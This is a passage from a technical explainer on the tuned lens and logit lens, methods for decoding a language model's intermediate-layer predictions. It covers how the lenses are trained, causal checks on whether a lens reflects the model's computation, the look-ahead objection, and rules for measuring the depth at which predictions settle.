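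Belrose and colleagues report that their code trains a full set of translators in under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. On a single A10 GPU, a lens for the small Pythia 160M took 3 hours and 39 minutes to train, according to a log by Levmckinney (2023), *pythia-160m-deduped*.

### Why the model's own output is the target

Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to predict the model's output rather than the next token in the text, so that training would not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", while the text has "Canberra". Training on the text would reward the lens for finding any trace of "Canberra" in the hidden state instead of predicting "Sydney", even if the later layers never use that trace. The model's output also provides a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each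 position, while the text provides only one correct token.

Because the final distribution comes first in the KL divergence, the loss is large when the lens assigns very little probability to a token that is likely under that distribution. The same ordering makes the lens average over cases it cannot tell apart. Suppose a translator cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of input, and the model's final probability for "Paris" is 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. The average loss is lowest when the lens gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 on both. A well-trained lens therefore spreads its probability when the state does not yet determine the outcome, or determines it only in a form that an affine map cannot read.

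A tuned lens can match the model's output without using the same information as the model. An early state may contain a cue that only correlates with the final answer, and a translator can learn to predict the answer from that cue at a layer where the model has not yet computed it. "Checking that a lens reports what the model computes" describes causal tests for this problem.

### Why each layer learns only a small matrix

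Earlier work on image classifiers trained a new output layer at each depth. The tuned lens keeps the model's unembedding and learns only a map from the residual stream to itself. For a stream of width $d$ and a vocabulary of size $V$, each learned matrix has $d \times d$ entries instead of $V \times d$.

For GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768, so a translator has 768 × 768 = 589,824 parameters in its matrix and 768 in its offset, or 590,592 in total. Twelve translators have about 7.1 million parameters, or 6% of the model's 124 million. A new unembedding for each layer would have 50,257 × 768, or 38.6 million, parameters. Twelve of them would have 463 million, nearly four times as many as the model.

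The number of parameters in each translator grows with the square of the width. The published lens for GPT-NeoX-20B has a width of 6,144 and 44 layers, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. Each translator therefore has 37.8 million parameters, and the whole lens has about 1.66 billion.

The smaller matrices also train better. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new unembedding instead took considerably more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

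### How much the readings improve

Belrose and colleagues compared the lenses by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability given to the true next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 20 tokens. They measured it on 16.4 million tokens held out of training. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the model families they tested, including GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM. Its curves also varied less between separately trained models, which makes it better suited to comparing depths across models. "Turning layer-by-layer predictions into a depth" gives layer-by-layer accuracy figures for GPT-2.

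Some improvement is unsurprising, because the logit lens is one of the settings that training can reach. The improvement on held-out text shows that the translators learned something general about each layer. More strikingly, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B at layers before 21, where even the version of the logit lens that keeps the last layer had failed.

In the published results, the tuned lens includes the model's last layer for GPT-Neo but not for Pythia, GPT-2 or OPT, so depths in GPT-Neo are not directly comparable with depths in the other models. Belrose and colleagues tried both arrangements on BLOOM 560M, and the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in each.

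The trajectories also differ between texts. On the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, the tuned lens for Pythia 12B became very confident at early layers once the model had read "It was the best of times". Belrose and colleagues think the model had partly memorised the passage. If they are right, a familiar quotation is a poor test of where predictions usually crystallise.

### Using a translator on another layer or model

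If basis drift is gradual, a translator trained on one layer should work fairly well on its neighbours. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B by measuring a transfer penalty, which is a translator's loss on another layer minus its loss on the layer it was trained for. Penalties were low overall, especially between nearby layers. They also tended to be lower when the two layers had more similar covariance matrices. The Spearman correlation between penalty and similarity, which compares their rankings and can run from −1 to 1, was −0.78.

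The correlation supports the idea that translators correct for drift, but distance between layers could explain part of it. Layers that are far apart have less similar covariances and also hold different information about the next token, and even a perfect change of basis cannot recover information that an early layer lacks.

The same problem affects another of their findings. The penalty was higher when a translator from a layer with the outlier dimensions was tested on a layer without them than in the reverse case. But the layers without outliers are also the earliest, where any lens would have a higher loss. The asymmetry may therefore partly reflect how poorly the output can be predicted from those layers.

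Because translators transfer easily between layers, code that mistakenly pairs each state with the next layer's translator will probably still produce sensible-looking readings, but the reported depth will be wrong by one. Checking the last layer against the model's output can miss this error, because the last state needs no translator.

#### From LLaMA to Vicuna

Translators can also carry over to a fine-tuned model, one that has had further training for a particular use. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They copied the translators and used Vicuna's own unembedding. For comparison, they trained another lens on Vicuna, using the same kind of general text.

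On a set of chat conversations, there was no significant difference between the two lenses. On general text, the copied lens had a KL divergence from Vicuna's output that was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. The paper concludes that fine-tuning barely changes the representations that the lens uses. That fits the chat result, but the worst case on general text is sizeable, at more than one bit per token, since English tokens average around four bytes. A copied lens is good enough for a first look at a chat model, but a claim that fine-tuning moved a prediction by two layers needs a lens trained on each model, because a poor fit could produce the same shift.

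### Linear shortcuts

Another group developed a similar method at about the same time. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) fits a matrix that predicts the hidden state at a later layer from the state at an earlier one. The method runs many texts through the model, takes one random position from each, and uses linear regression to minimise the squared error:

$$\sum_s \big\|A\,h^{(s)}_L - h^{(s)}_{L'}\big\|^2.$$

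Here $s$ runs over the texts, $L$ is the earlier layer and $L'$ is the later one. If $L'$ is the last layer, decoding the predicted state gives a reading much like the tuned lens's.

The map has no offset, so it can reproduce a constant contribution from later layers only if the earlier states have a nearly constant component along some direction. The matrix can then turn that component into the contribution.

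The loss is a more important difference. Squared error measures how close two hidden states are, which may not match how close their predictions are. In the toy model, let the target state be (2, 1), which decodes to A. An estimate of (1.4, 1.6) has a squared error of 0.72 but decodes to B. An estimate of (5, 1) has a squared error of 9 and still decodes to A. In a real model, outlier dimensions account for much of the squared error whether or not they affect the next token. The tuned lens's KL loss penalises an error only to the extent that it changes the output distribution.

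Linear regression has an exact solution, so it needs no learning rate or step count. The target can also be the state at any later layer. For example, a researcher can measure how well the state at layer 5 predicts the state at layer 9, which may be more useful when the feature of interest is not a next-token prediction.

*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) cuts the map to 2% of the full matrix's parameters by replacing that matrix with two thin ones, which pass the state through a bottleneck 1% as wide as the stream. It fits them by gradient descent on the squared error. Such a map can transmit only a few directions (about eight for GPT-2 small), so a reading may fail because the bottleneck discarded the relevant direction.

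*Estimating Prediction Confidence with Tuned Lens*, in the documentation for the interpretability toolkit Inseq, treats the tuned lens and the linear shortcut as serving the same purpose. Belrose and colleagues left a direct comparison of the two for later work. For next-token readings, the tuned lens is the safer choice because its loss measures the quantity the researcher will interpret.

### Data and held-out checks

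AlignmentResearch's *tuned-lens* collection has trained lenses for several models, including GPT-2, GPT-NeoX-20B, LLaMA 13B and OPT-1.3B. The configuration files can record the model revision and a fingerprint of the unembedding, so users can check that a lens matches their model.

The training text for a new lens should resemble the model's pretraining data but ideally not be part of it, because a model may be unusually confident on text it has memorised. The official Tuned Lens guide, *Training and evaluating lenses*, uses the validation split of the Pile, a large public text collection, for training and the test split for evaluation. If the aim is to study code or chat, the evaluation should also include held-out code or chat.

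Training takes little time, but the amount of text still matters. The documentation from coairesearch recommends at least 100 diverse texts, and its examples are single sentences. A hundred such sentences might contain 1,500 tokens, while one translator for GPT-2 small has 590,592 parameters. In the extreme case, where the text has fewer token positions than the residual stream has dimensions, a matrix can usually map each training state to any chosen vector. The lens could then reproduce the model's output on its training text from almost any layer, and every prediction would seem to crystallise at the start.

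Held-out KL at each layer reveals this kind of overfitting, and is more informative when compared with two baselines. One is the logit lens, which the tuned lens should match or beat. The other always predicts the model's average output distribution, regardless of the hidden state. If the tuned lens barely beats that average at layer 2, its top tokens there are mostly common words supplied by the offset. If the exact layer matters, training a second lens on different text shows how much the answer depends on the training run.

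### When the plain logit lens is enough

The logit lens has no trained parameters, so if it shows "Paris" at layer 10, no translator can have learned to put it there. But when it fails to show a prediction, that result needs checking with a tuned lens, as does any finding that a prediction appears late, any comparison between model families, and any measure based on the full distribution.

*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* tested the logit lens on GPT-2 small with 60 prompts and found that the model's own top token had a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer. The Jacobian lens, which, like the tuned lens, is meant to correct for changes between layers, gave worse ranks at all eleven layers tested. But part of the logit lens's success came from favouring common tokens. Removing a constant term that tracks token frequency worsened its median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910.

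Some measurements are also less sensitive to the lens's faults. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied when an open model can stand in for a closed one. They gave five open models true-or-false questions, removed one sentence at a time from the prompt, and used the logit lens to measure how each removal changed the balance between the two answers at each layer. Over the first 55% of the depth, the effects of removing each sentence were only weakly correlated between models, with a squared correlation of about 0.08 or less. The correlation rose sharply between 55% and 70%, and its square reached about 0.40 at the end.

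Chlenski and colleagues then repeated the analysis with tuned lenses, trained on separate questions and tested on 100 held-out prompts. Changing the lens did not appear to affect their results significantly. They call the check exploratory because it used one random seed and only some layers. Their measure also compares two readings from the same layer, so most of any missing constant cancels out, and squared correlation ignores differences in scale. The logit lens is a reasonable choice for contrasting two answers in this way, but the result gives much less support for using it to find the layer at which a whole next-token distribution settles.

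## Checking that a lens reports what the model computes

Training pushes a tuned lens's readings towards the model's final output, so a plausible reading at layer 10 is weak evidence that the model has computed that prediction by then. Belrose and colleagues proposed three checks. One compares average token probabilities, and it should come first because it needs only stored readings. The other two alter the hidden states and compare how the lens's output and the model's output change. A lens can pass all three checks and still show an answer some layers before the model has computed it.

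### Bias in the average probabilities

To measure bias, average the lens's distributions over a large sample of token positions, do the same for the model's final distributions, and compare the results. If $\bar q_L(v)$ and $\bar p(v)$ are the two average probabilities of token $v$, the bias at layer $L$ is

$$D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_L).$$

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even in the version that keeps the model's last layer. This means that the lens's average probability for a typical token in the model's output is 16 to 32 times too low. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ by only 0.0068 bits from those of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size. The tuned lens had much lower bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

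Bias matters because people often describe a prediction trajectory as a belief that changes as evidence comes in. A rational forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold tomorrow. A forecaster who already expects to raise their estimate should raise it now.

Suppose the lens at layer 10 gives "the" an average probability of 0.2%, while the model's final average is 5% and 5% of the next tokens really are "the". A gambler who pays 0.2 cents per position for a ticket worth a dollar when "the" comes next will gain an average of 4.8 cents each time, without reading any of the text. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the readings of a biased lens do not behave like beliefs. The probability of "the" would rise between layer 10 and the end on most prompts, so we learn little from that rise about a particular prompt.

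However, a biased reading could reflect the state at layer 10 as well as the lens, because training never requires that state to support a calibrated forecast.

Low bias is also easy to achieve. A lens that ignores the hidden state and always returns the model's average output has a bias of exactly zero. In a tuned lens, training works towards low bias directly. Leaving out the normalisation, the best offset is the one for which

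$$W_U^{\top}(\bar q_L - \bar p) = 0,$$

which forces the two averages to agree along as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions. A large bias in a tuned lens therefore suggests a failed training run or unsuitable evaluation text, while a small one mostly confirms that training worked.

The bias check also needs a measure of how much the readings vary, such as the average KL divergence of each reading from the lens's average reading. If this is close to zero, the lens is giving nearly the same answer everywhere. Scores based on token ranks need the same precaution, because the constant term that improved the logit lens's ranks in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency.

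### Directions that matter to both

Causal basis extraction finds the directions in the hidden state that affect the lens most, then tests whether they also affect the model. The steps at one layer are:

1. Choose a direction $v$ of length 1 and erase it by mean ablation, which sets each state's component along $v$ to the average over a dataset.
2. Measure the influence of $v$, which is the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after the erasure.
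3. Search for the direction with the greatest influence.
4. Repeat the search among directions at right angles to all those already found.
5. Run the model on new text, erase each direction from the states at that layer, let the later layers run, and measure how far the final output moves.
6. Compare each direction's influence on the lens with its influence on the model.

If $\bar h$ is the average hidden state, the influence in step 2 is

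$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{lens}(h)\,\|\,\mathrm{lens}(h - (v\cdot(h-\bar h))\,v)\big)\big].$$

In the toy model used for the logit lens, the state at layer 1 was (2, 1). If the average state there is (0.5, 1), erasing the first coordinate gives (0.5, 1), which lowers the probability of A from 0.73 to 0.36, a divergence of 0.29 nats. Erasing the second coordinate changes nothing, because it already equals its average.

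Belrose and colleagues ran the search on a batch of 131,072 tokens with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser. Each search has fewer directions to choose from than the one before, so influence should fall from one direction to the next. The optimiser sometimes misses the best direction, so they sort the list by influence at the end. A full run takes a lot of compute because it needs one search for every dimension of the stream at every layer. Someone who only wants to verify one crystallisation point can run it at that layer and its neighbours.

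At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a 24-layer model, the Spearman correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a strong effect on the lens and a weak one on the model. The model was more sensitive than the lens overall, and erasing even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

This is good evidence that the lens at that layer does not depend on something the model ignores. But the correlation of 0.89 probably overstates how similar the two computations are, because mean ablation changes a state most along directions where states vary a lot, and such directions will affect almost any readout. Ranking the same directions by variance alone would show how much of the correlation comes from this. Layer 18 is also fairly late, and agreement is harder to achieve early in the model, where more computation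 separates the state from the output.

The check is better at finding irrelevant directions in the lens than at finding relevant ones that the lens misses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives an example of missed directions in its study of function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its hidden state. The vectors changed the model's behaviour, but decoding them did not reveal the task's answers. A tuned lens helped most in a base version of Mistral, where the share of the top 50 tokens that matched a correct output rose from 3.4% to 5.3%. The vectors may encode an instruction instead of an answer, or encode the answer in a form that no affine map can read. In either case, a state can influence the answer even when a tuned lens does not show that answer.

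### Changes in the same direction

A lens's output and the model's output can depend on the same direction in a hidden state but respond to it differently. Stimulus-response alignment tests for this by changing the hidden state and comparing which tokens gain or lose probability in each output.

Belrose and colleagues take the ten most influential directions that causal basis extraction finds for a layer. At one token position, they replace the state's components along those directions with the components from another randomly chosen text. The change in the lens's output is the stimulus. They then run the later layers on the altered state, and the change in the model's final output is the response.

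They express both changes as shifts in log probability relative to the average shift, and give more weight to tokens to which the model originally gave high probability. The alignment is the cosine between the two sets of shifts. It is 1 if the same tokens rise and fall in the same proportions, 0 if the shifts are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

For example, with three equally weighted tokens A, B and C, suppose the swap moves the lens's probabilities from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so A gains on the other two. The model's probabilities go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so B and C exchange probabilities and A stays at 0.6. The alignment is zero, although both outputs changed substantially. Causal basis extraction records only the size of each change, so it would treat these directions as important to both.

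In Pythia 160M, alignment rose with depth, as expected, because fewer layers remain between the altered state and the output. Comparing the lenses at the same layer is more informative. Alignment was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, with each lens tested on its own ten directions. This is modest evidence for the tuned lens, from one small model. Alignment also ignores the size of the changes, so a swap that greatly changes the lens's reading but barely changes the model's output can still score 1.

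### The look-ahead objection

The main objection to the tuned lens concerns timing, and has four premises:

1. Training rewards a translator only for matching the model's final output.
2. An early hidden state contains cues that predict the final output.
3. A translator can learn which outputs usually follow a cue and go straight from the cue to the output.
4. The model may need several more layers to get from the same cue to the same output.

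If all four premises hold, the lens can show an answer at a layer where the model has only the cue, and the prediction will seem to crystallise earlier than it does. The first premise follows from the training loss. The second is hard to dispute, since the input text is a cue. The third holds only for connections that an affine map can capture, which excludes answers that depend on combining two cues nonlinearly. The fourth needs evidence from real models.

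*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to an internal state would affect the output, on average across many texts. One prompt has the answer "red", which the model reaches through the unstated step "Mars". In successive layers, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" as its top token from 38% of the way through the model.

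Gurnee and colleagues think that the translator identifies what kind of token will come next and then outputs the most likely token of that kind. On this account, the early "red" might just be a common colour that happened to be right. Asking the same question about a blue planet would test this. If the tuned lens still showed "red" in the early layers, it would have detected only that the next token would be a colour.

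They also assembled six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The tuned lens recovered these concepts less well than the other two lenses did, and it recovered almost none on the association and poetry prompts. Those two sets are a poor test because the next token was a full stop or a line break, which any next-token lens should predict. The other four sets support Barez and colleagues' warning that a tuned lens can show something close to the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. They do not show that the model lacked information about "red" at 38% depth, since a state can hold an intermediate concept and a tentative answer at once.

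*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) argues, on the contrary, that a lens trained on the model's own output cannot learn anything beyond what the model has already computed. The experiment uses sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose ideal next-token predictions are known exactly. The lens's predictions from the early to middle layers were closer to the ideal than the model's final output. Because the lens was not trained on the ideal predictions, the paper attributes their accuracy to the model, and suggests that later layers make the output worse by applying patterns learned in pretraining.

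The argument shows that the lens did not get the right answer from outside the model. It does not rule out look-ahead, because the lens is trained to match the output of the whole model, including layers that have not yet run. The middle layers may also appear accurate because a translator cannot reproduce deviations in the final output that the early state does not predict. If those deviations are mostly errors, leaving them out brings the reading closer to the ideal, even if no layer of the model held such a good prediction.

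#### What the causal checks leave open

The two causal checks address only part of the objection. Suppose the state at layer 12 contains the cue "Mars", which the lens's translator turns into "red" but the model itself doesn't turn into "red" until layer 20. Erasing the cue removes "red" from both the lens's reading and the model's output, and replacing it with a cue for Neptune changes both to "blue". The lens therefore passes both checks at layer 12, even though the model does not derive the colour until layer 20.

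The checks rule out a translator that relies on a cue the later layers never use, which would be a more serious fault. If a tuned lens passes them, that supports the claim that the state at layer 12 contains information that leads to "red", but not that the model has finished working out "red" by then.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) distinguishes learning a correlation from measuring an effect. A least-squares fit gives the affine map that best predicts the output from the state, while the Jacobian lens averages the derivative of the output with respect to the state. The map's slope equals the average derivative if the states follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose the later layers compute $x^3$ from a number $x$. If $x$ has a standard Gaussian distribution, the best-fitting slope and the average derivative are both 3. If $x$ is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still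 3 but the best-fitting slope is 1.

The tuned lens minimises KL divergence instead of squared error, so the result applies to it only by analogy. Still, the result suggests comparing the tuned lens with the Jacobian lens and treating a disagreement as a sign of possible look-ahead. This works only where the Jacobian lens gives interpretable readings. Gurnee and colleagues found its readings mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* attributes such early failures to curvature in the later layers and to non-Gaussian states.

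Testing the timing requires an intervention that does not involve the lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* includes one for multiple-choice tasks. The researchers ran a model on a sentiment question with the answers "positive" and "negative", then copied the hidden state at the answer position into a run on an exam question with options A to D. When they copied the state from an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters. From some layer onwards, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

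They compared this switch with a transition layer taken from the tuned lens, defined as the first layer at which all the top tokens are valid options. The two agreed well in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the transition too late, because invalid tokens such as "neutral" stayed near the top. If the lens were looking ahead, it should have placed the transition too early. This is limited evidence against look-ahead, though, because requiring all the top tokens to be valid delays the lens's transition and could hide some of it. The test also covers only when the model settles on a set of options, so the lens could still show the chosen answer before the model has selected it.

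### Are early frequent tokens the model's guess?

The same study's main result depends on how much one trusts the tuned lens in the first few layers. The researchers cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points and recorded the lens's top token at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but about a third of the final ones. Around 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer.

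The tuned lens shows common tokens in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* interprets this as "Guess-then-Refine", in which the model first predicts common words, then replaces them as it processes more context. The logit lens shows mostly rare tokens there, but it probably cannot decode those layers, so the disagreement is not evidence against the tuned lens. Still, the early guess has no independent support, and the common tokens could instead be a default that the tuned lens learned for states it cannot decode.

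In the first of two checks, the researchers computed the average probability of each token in the vocabulary at four intermediate layers of Pythia-6.9B. The tuned lens's averages matched those of the final layer, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. The researchers concluded that the tuned lens does not favour common tokens.

This check applies the bias check to each token separately, and it cannot distinguish a guess based on the context from a default output. A lens that returned the model's average output at every position would pass this check perfectly. Its top token would be the same common word everywhere, even if that word's probability was only 5%. Common tokens can therefore dominate the top rank without receiving excess probability on average.

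The second check tested whether the translators had learned to decode only frequent tokens, because these have more influence on the KL divergence loss. The researchers trained new lenses in which "the", which makes up 4–5% of the text, contributed a thousandth of its usual amount to the loss. This was meant to give it the influence of a token ranked between 101 and 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers.

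This is stronger evidence, because it shows that "the" does not need its own large share of the loss to appear early. But every other token, including common ones such as "of" and "and", kept its full weight. If common tokens share a direction in the unembedding, as the correlation with token frequency in GPT-2 suggests, an offset that raises the other common ones will also raise "the". Reducing the weight of all the common tokens together would be a better test.

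Common tokens dominate only in the early layers, but that does not rule out a fault in the loss. The researchers also argue that such a fault would show up at every layer, since every translator has the same loss. But the best prediction from an uninformative state is close to the average output, and later states are more informative, so the same loss will produce a default prediction in the early layers and specific predictions later on.

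Evidence from another model favours the default. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the matrix in each translator was close to the identity, and removing the offset made the tuned lens almost identical to the logit lens. The tuned lens's whole advantage at those layers came from the offset, which is the same for every input. This may not hold for Pythia. Also, if the Sonnet translators started at the identity, as is usual, with longer training they might have extracted more information from the states.

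A pure default cannot explain everything in Pythia-6.9B either. About 20% of the first layer's common-token predictions were still the prediction at the last layer. Even if "the" were twice as frequent in the model's predictions as in the text, a lens that always gave "the" would be right only about 10% of the time. The first layer's readings therefore seem to carry some information about the input, perhaps only which words tend to follow the current one. Most likely, the early common tokens come mainly from the lens's default, adjusted by such local cues. The checks do not show that the model itself predicts these words early and later replaces them.

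*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so nearer layer 20. It concludes that easier words need fewer layers. But if "the" ranks first by default in early layers, it will appear to crystallise early whenever it is also the final prediction. The paper also records the last time a token reaches the top rank, but this does not solve the problem, because a default token that is also the final prediction may never lose that rank.

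This problem affects their results on factual answers less. In three-token answers, Pythia-6.9B's first token reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Most of these tokens are too rare to be defaults, although the model may be able to predict "York" from little more than the preceding "New". For common words, one remedy is to divide the lens's probability for each token by the model's average probability for that token before ranking. "The" then ranks highly only where the hidden state favours it more than usual.

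## Turning layer-by-layer predictions into a depth

A lens gives a distribution over tokens at each layer, so a rule is needed to turn these distributions into a single depth. Published rules place the answer's arrival in Llama-3.1-8B anywhere from 47% to 92% of the way through the model. The spread is partly because the rules are based on different events, such as the first layer where a token ranks top or the last layer where the top token changes. It is also partly because some rules are applied to the model's final prediction and others to the correct token.

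### Six rules applied to one trajectory

Suppose a 12-layer model reads a multiple-choice question with options A, B and C. The correct answer is A, but the model answers B. The table shows invented lens readings at the position just before the answer. For the KL column, all tokens other than A, B and C count as a single token.

| Layer | Top token | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Rank of B | KL(final ‖ layer), nats |
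|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | the | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | over 50 | over 6 |
| 3 | the | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 8 | 3.42 |
| 4 | A | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 3 | 1.97 |
| 5 | B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 6 | A | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 7 | B | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 8 | B | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 9 | B | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 10 | B | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.03 |
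| 11 | B | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |

Six common rules give six different depths for the final token, B.

| Rule | Definition | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into the top k | First layer at which B ranks among the top k tokens (here k = 10) | 3 |
| First appearance | First layer at which B ranks first | 5 |
| Prediction depth | First layer from which B ranks first at every later layer | 7 |
| Steepest rise | Layer at which P(B) increases most over the layer before | 8 |
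| Stable order of options | First layer from which the options keep their final order (B, C, A) | 9 |
| KL threshold | First layer from which the KL stays below a set value (here 0.1 nats) | 10 |

Entry into the top k never comes after first appearance, because a token at the top is also in the top k. First appearance never comes after prediction depth, because a token that stays at the top from some layer onwards must have reached the top by that layer. The other three rules can give almost any depth relative to these. For example, the options could reach their final order while "the" still outranks all of them.

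The rules are also sensitive to different things. If A had briefly regained first place at layer 10, the prediction depth would have moved from 7 to 11, while the first appearance would have stayed at 5. The KL rule depends heavily on its threshold, with 1 nat giving layer 5 and 0.1 nats giving layer 10. The steepest-rise rule needs no threshold, but it always returns a layer, even when the probability climbs almost evenly. It also finds the middle of a change rather than its end, so B's probability at layer 8 is still only 0.62.

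A small difference in definition can shift the depth by one. Belrose and colleagues define prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. B is the top token from the output of layer 7 onwards. Layers are counted from 0, so layer 7 is the eighth and their definition gives a depth of 8.

### The final token and the correct token

The same rules give different results for A, the correct answer. It first reaches the top rank at layer 4, loses it, regains it at layer 6 and then loses it for good, so it has a first appearance but no prediction depth.

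The token the model finally predicts always ranks first at the last layer, so every rule that tracks it returns some layer. The correct token may never rank first, or even in the top ten, at any layer, so a study that tracks it needs a separate category for these cases, and its results depend on how it handles them.

Tracking the model's final output token across layers shows when the prediction settles, whether or not it is right, while tracking the correct token shows when that token becomes the top prediction. Accuracy by layer, a common summary, only measures how often the correct token is on top. It could stay at 40% from layer 6 to layer 11 while the top prediction kept changing in the other 60% of cases.

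### Accuracy by layer in GPT-2 small

Balogh measured how often each lens's top token matched the next token in 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The last column of the table shows the depth at which the correct token first became the tuned lens's top token.

| State | Logit lens | Tuned lens | First correct (tuned lens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
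| Layer 1 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| Layer 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| Layer 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| Layer 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 4.0% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 3.4% |
| Layer 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 5.9% |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.9% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 3.7% |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 3.0% |
| Never | – | – | 53.0% |

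Under the tuned lens, accuracy rises by 5.6, 5.1 and 5.2 points at layers 7, 8 and 9, compared with an average of 1.7 points per layer over layers 1 to 6. Balogh calls layers 7 to 9 the decision phase. Accuracy under the logit lens also rises steeply at these layers, by 6.2, 5.7 and 6.8 points, but it then rises another 9.5 points over the last two layers, compared with 4.1 for the tuned lens. The extra 5.4 points arise because the states come to fit the unembedding, so they are not evidence of when GPT-2 finds the answer.

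Even with a table this regular, the depth depends on the lens and the rule for choosing a layer. Accuracy rises most steeply at layer 7 under the tuned lens and layer 9 under the logit lens. The tuned lens gains almost as much at layer 0 (5.5 points) as at layer 7, so a slightly different sample could have moved its steepest rise to layer 0. Accuracy passes half its final value at layer 7 under the tuned lens and layer 8 under the logit lens, and 90% of it at layers 10 and 11, respectively.

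#### Why 47% were correct at some layer but only 39% at the end

Balogh's last column counts the tokens that first reach the top rank at each layer, whether or not they stay there. It therefore measures first appearance rather than prediction depth, even though its label, "first lock-in", suggests that the token stays at the top from then on.

Excluding the tokens that were never correct, the column adds up to 46.9%. If every token had stayed correct once it became correct, accuracy at layer 11 would also be 46.9%, but it is 39.0%. The other 7.9% of tokens were correct at some earlier layer and wrong at the end, which is about one in six of the tokens that were ever correct.

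The losses build up throughout the network. By layer 4, 15.0% of tokens had been correct at some point, but only 12.6% were correct at layer 4 itself. At layer 11, another 3.0% became correct for the first time, but accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, so at least 1.3% of tokens went from right to wrong at that layer.

Some of these tokens were probably predicted correctly by luck. For example, an early layer might correctly predict "the" by default, and a later layer might then switch to a more specific but wrong word. Errors in the translators could add more such cases.

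Lens error cannot explain every case where a correct prediction is later lost. Balogh compared predictions just before and just after the last MLP on 77,950 tokens where seven selected neurons were all active. The MLP moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times. Only the MLP lies between the two readings, so the model itself caused those 3,530 losses.

The 53% of tokens that were never correct are not evidence of late crystallisation. GPT-2 may have settled on a wrong word at layer 3 for many of them, and much ordinary text has no single predictable continuation. The median layer at which the correct token first appears is 7 if this group is excluded, but 11 if the group is counted as layer 11.

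### Prediction depth as a measure of difficulty

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested whether prediction depth measures how hard an example is, an idea from earlier work on image classifiers, where examples that needed more layers had also taken longer to learn. They used the language model Pythia 12B, which has 143 checkpoints spaced evenly through training. They gave every checkpoint the same multiple-choice questions and recorded the training step after which the model's answer to each question stopped changing. They then found each question's prediction depth in the finished model and calculated the Spearman correlation between this depth and the recorded training step.

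With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks in the published table, ranging from 0.16 on RTE to 0.66 on PiQA. RTE tests whether one sentence follows from another, and PiQA tests everyday physical reasoning. The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens on 8 of the tasks. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. Using only the logit lens would have led to the conclusion that QQP questions learned late tended to be settled in early layers.

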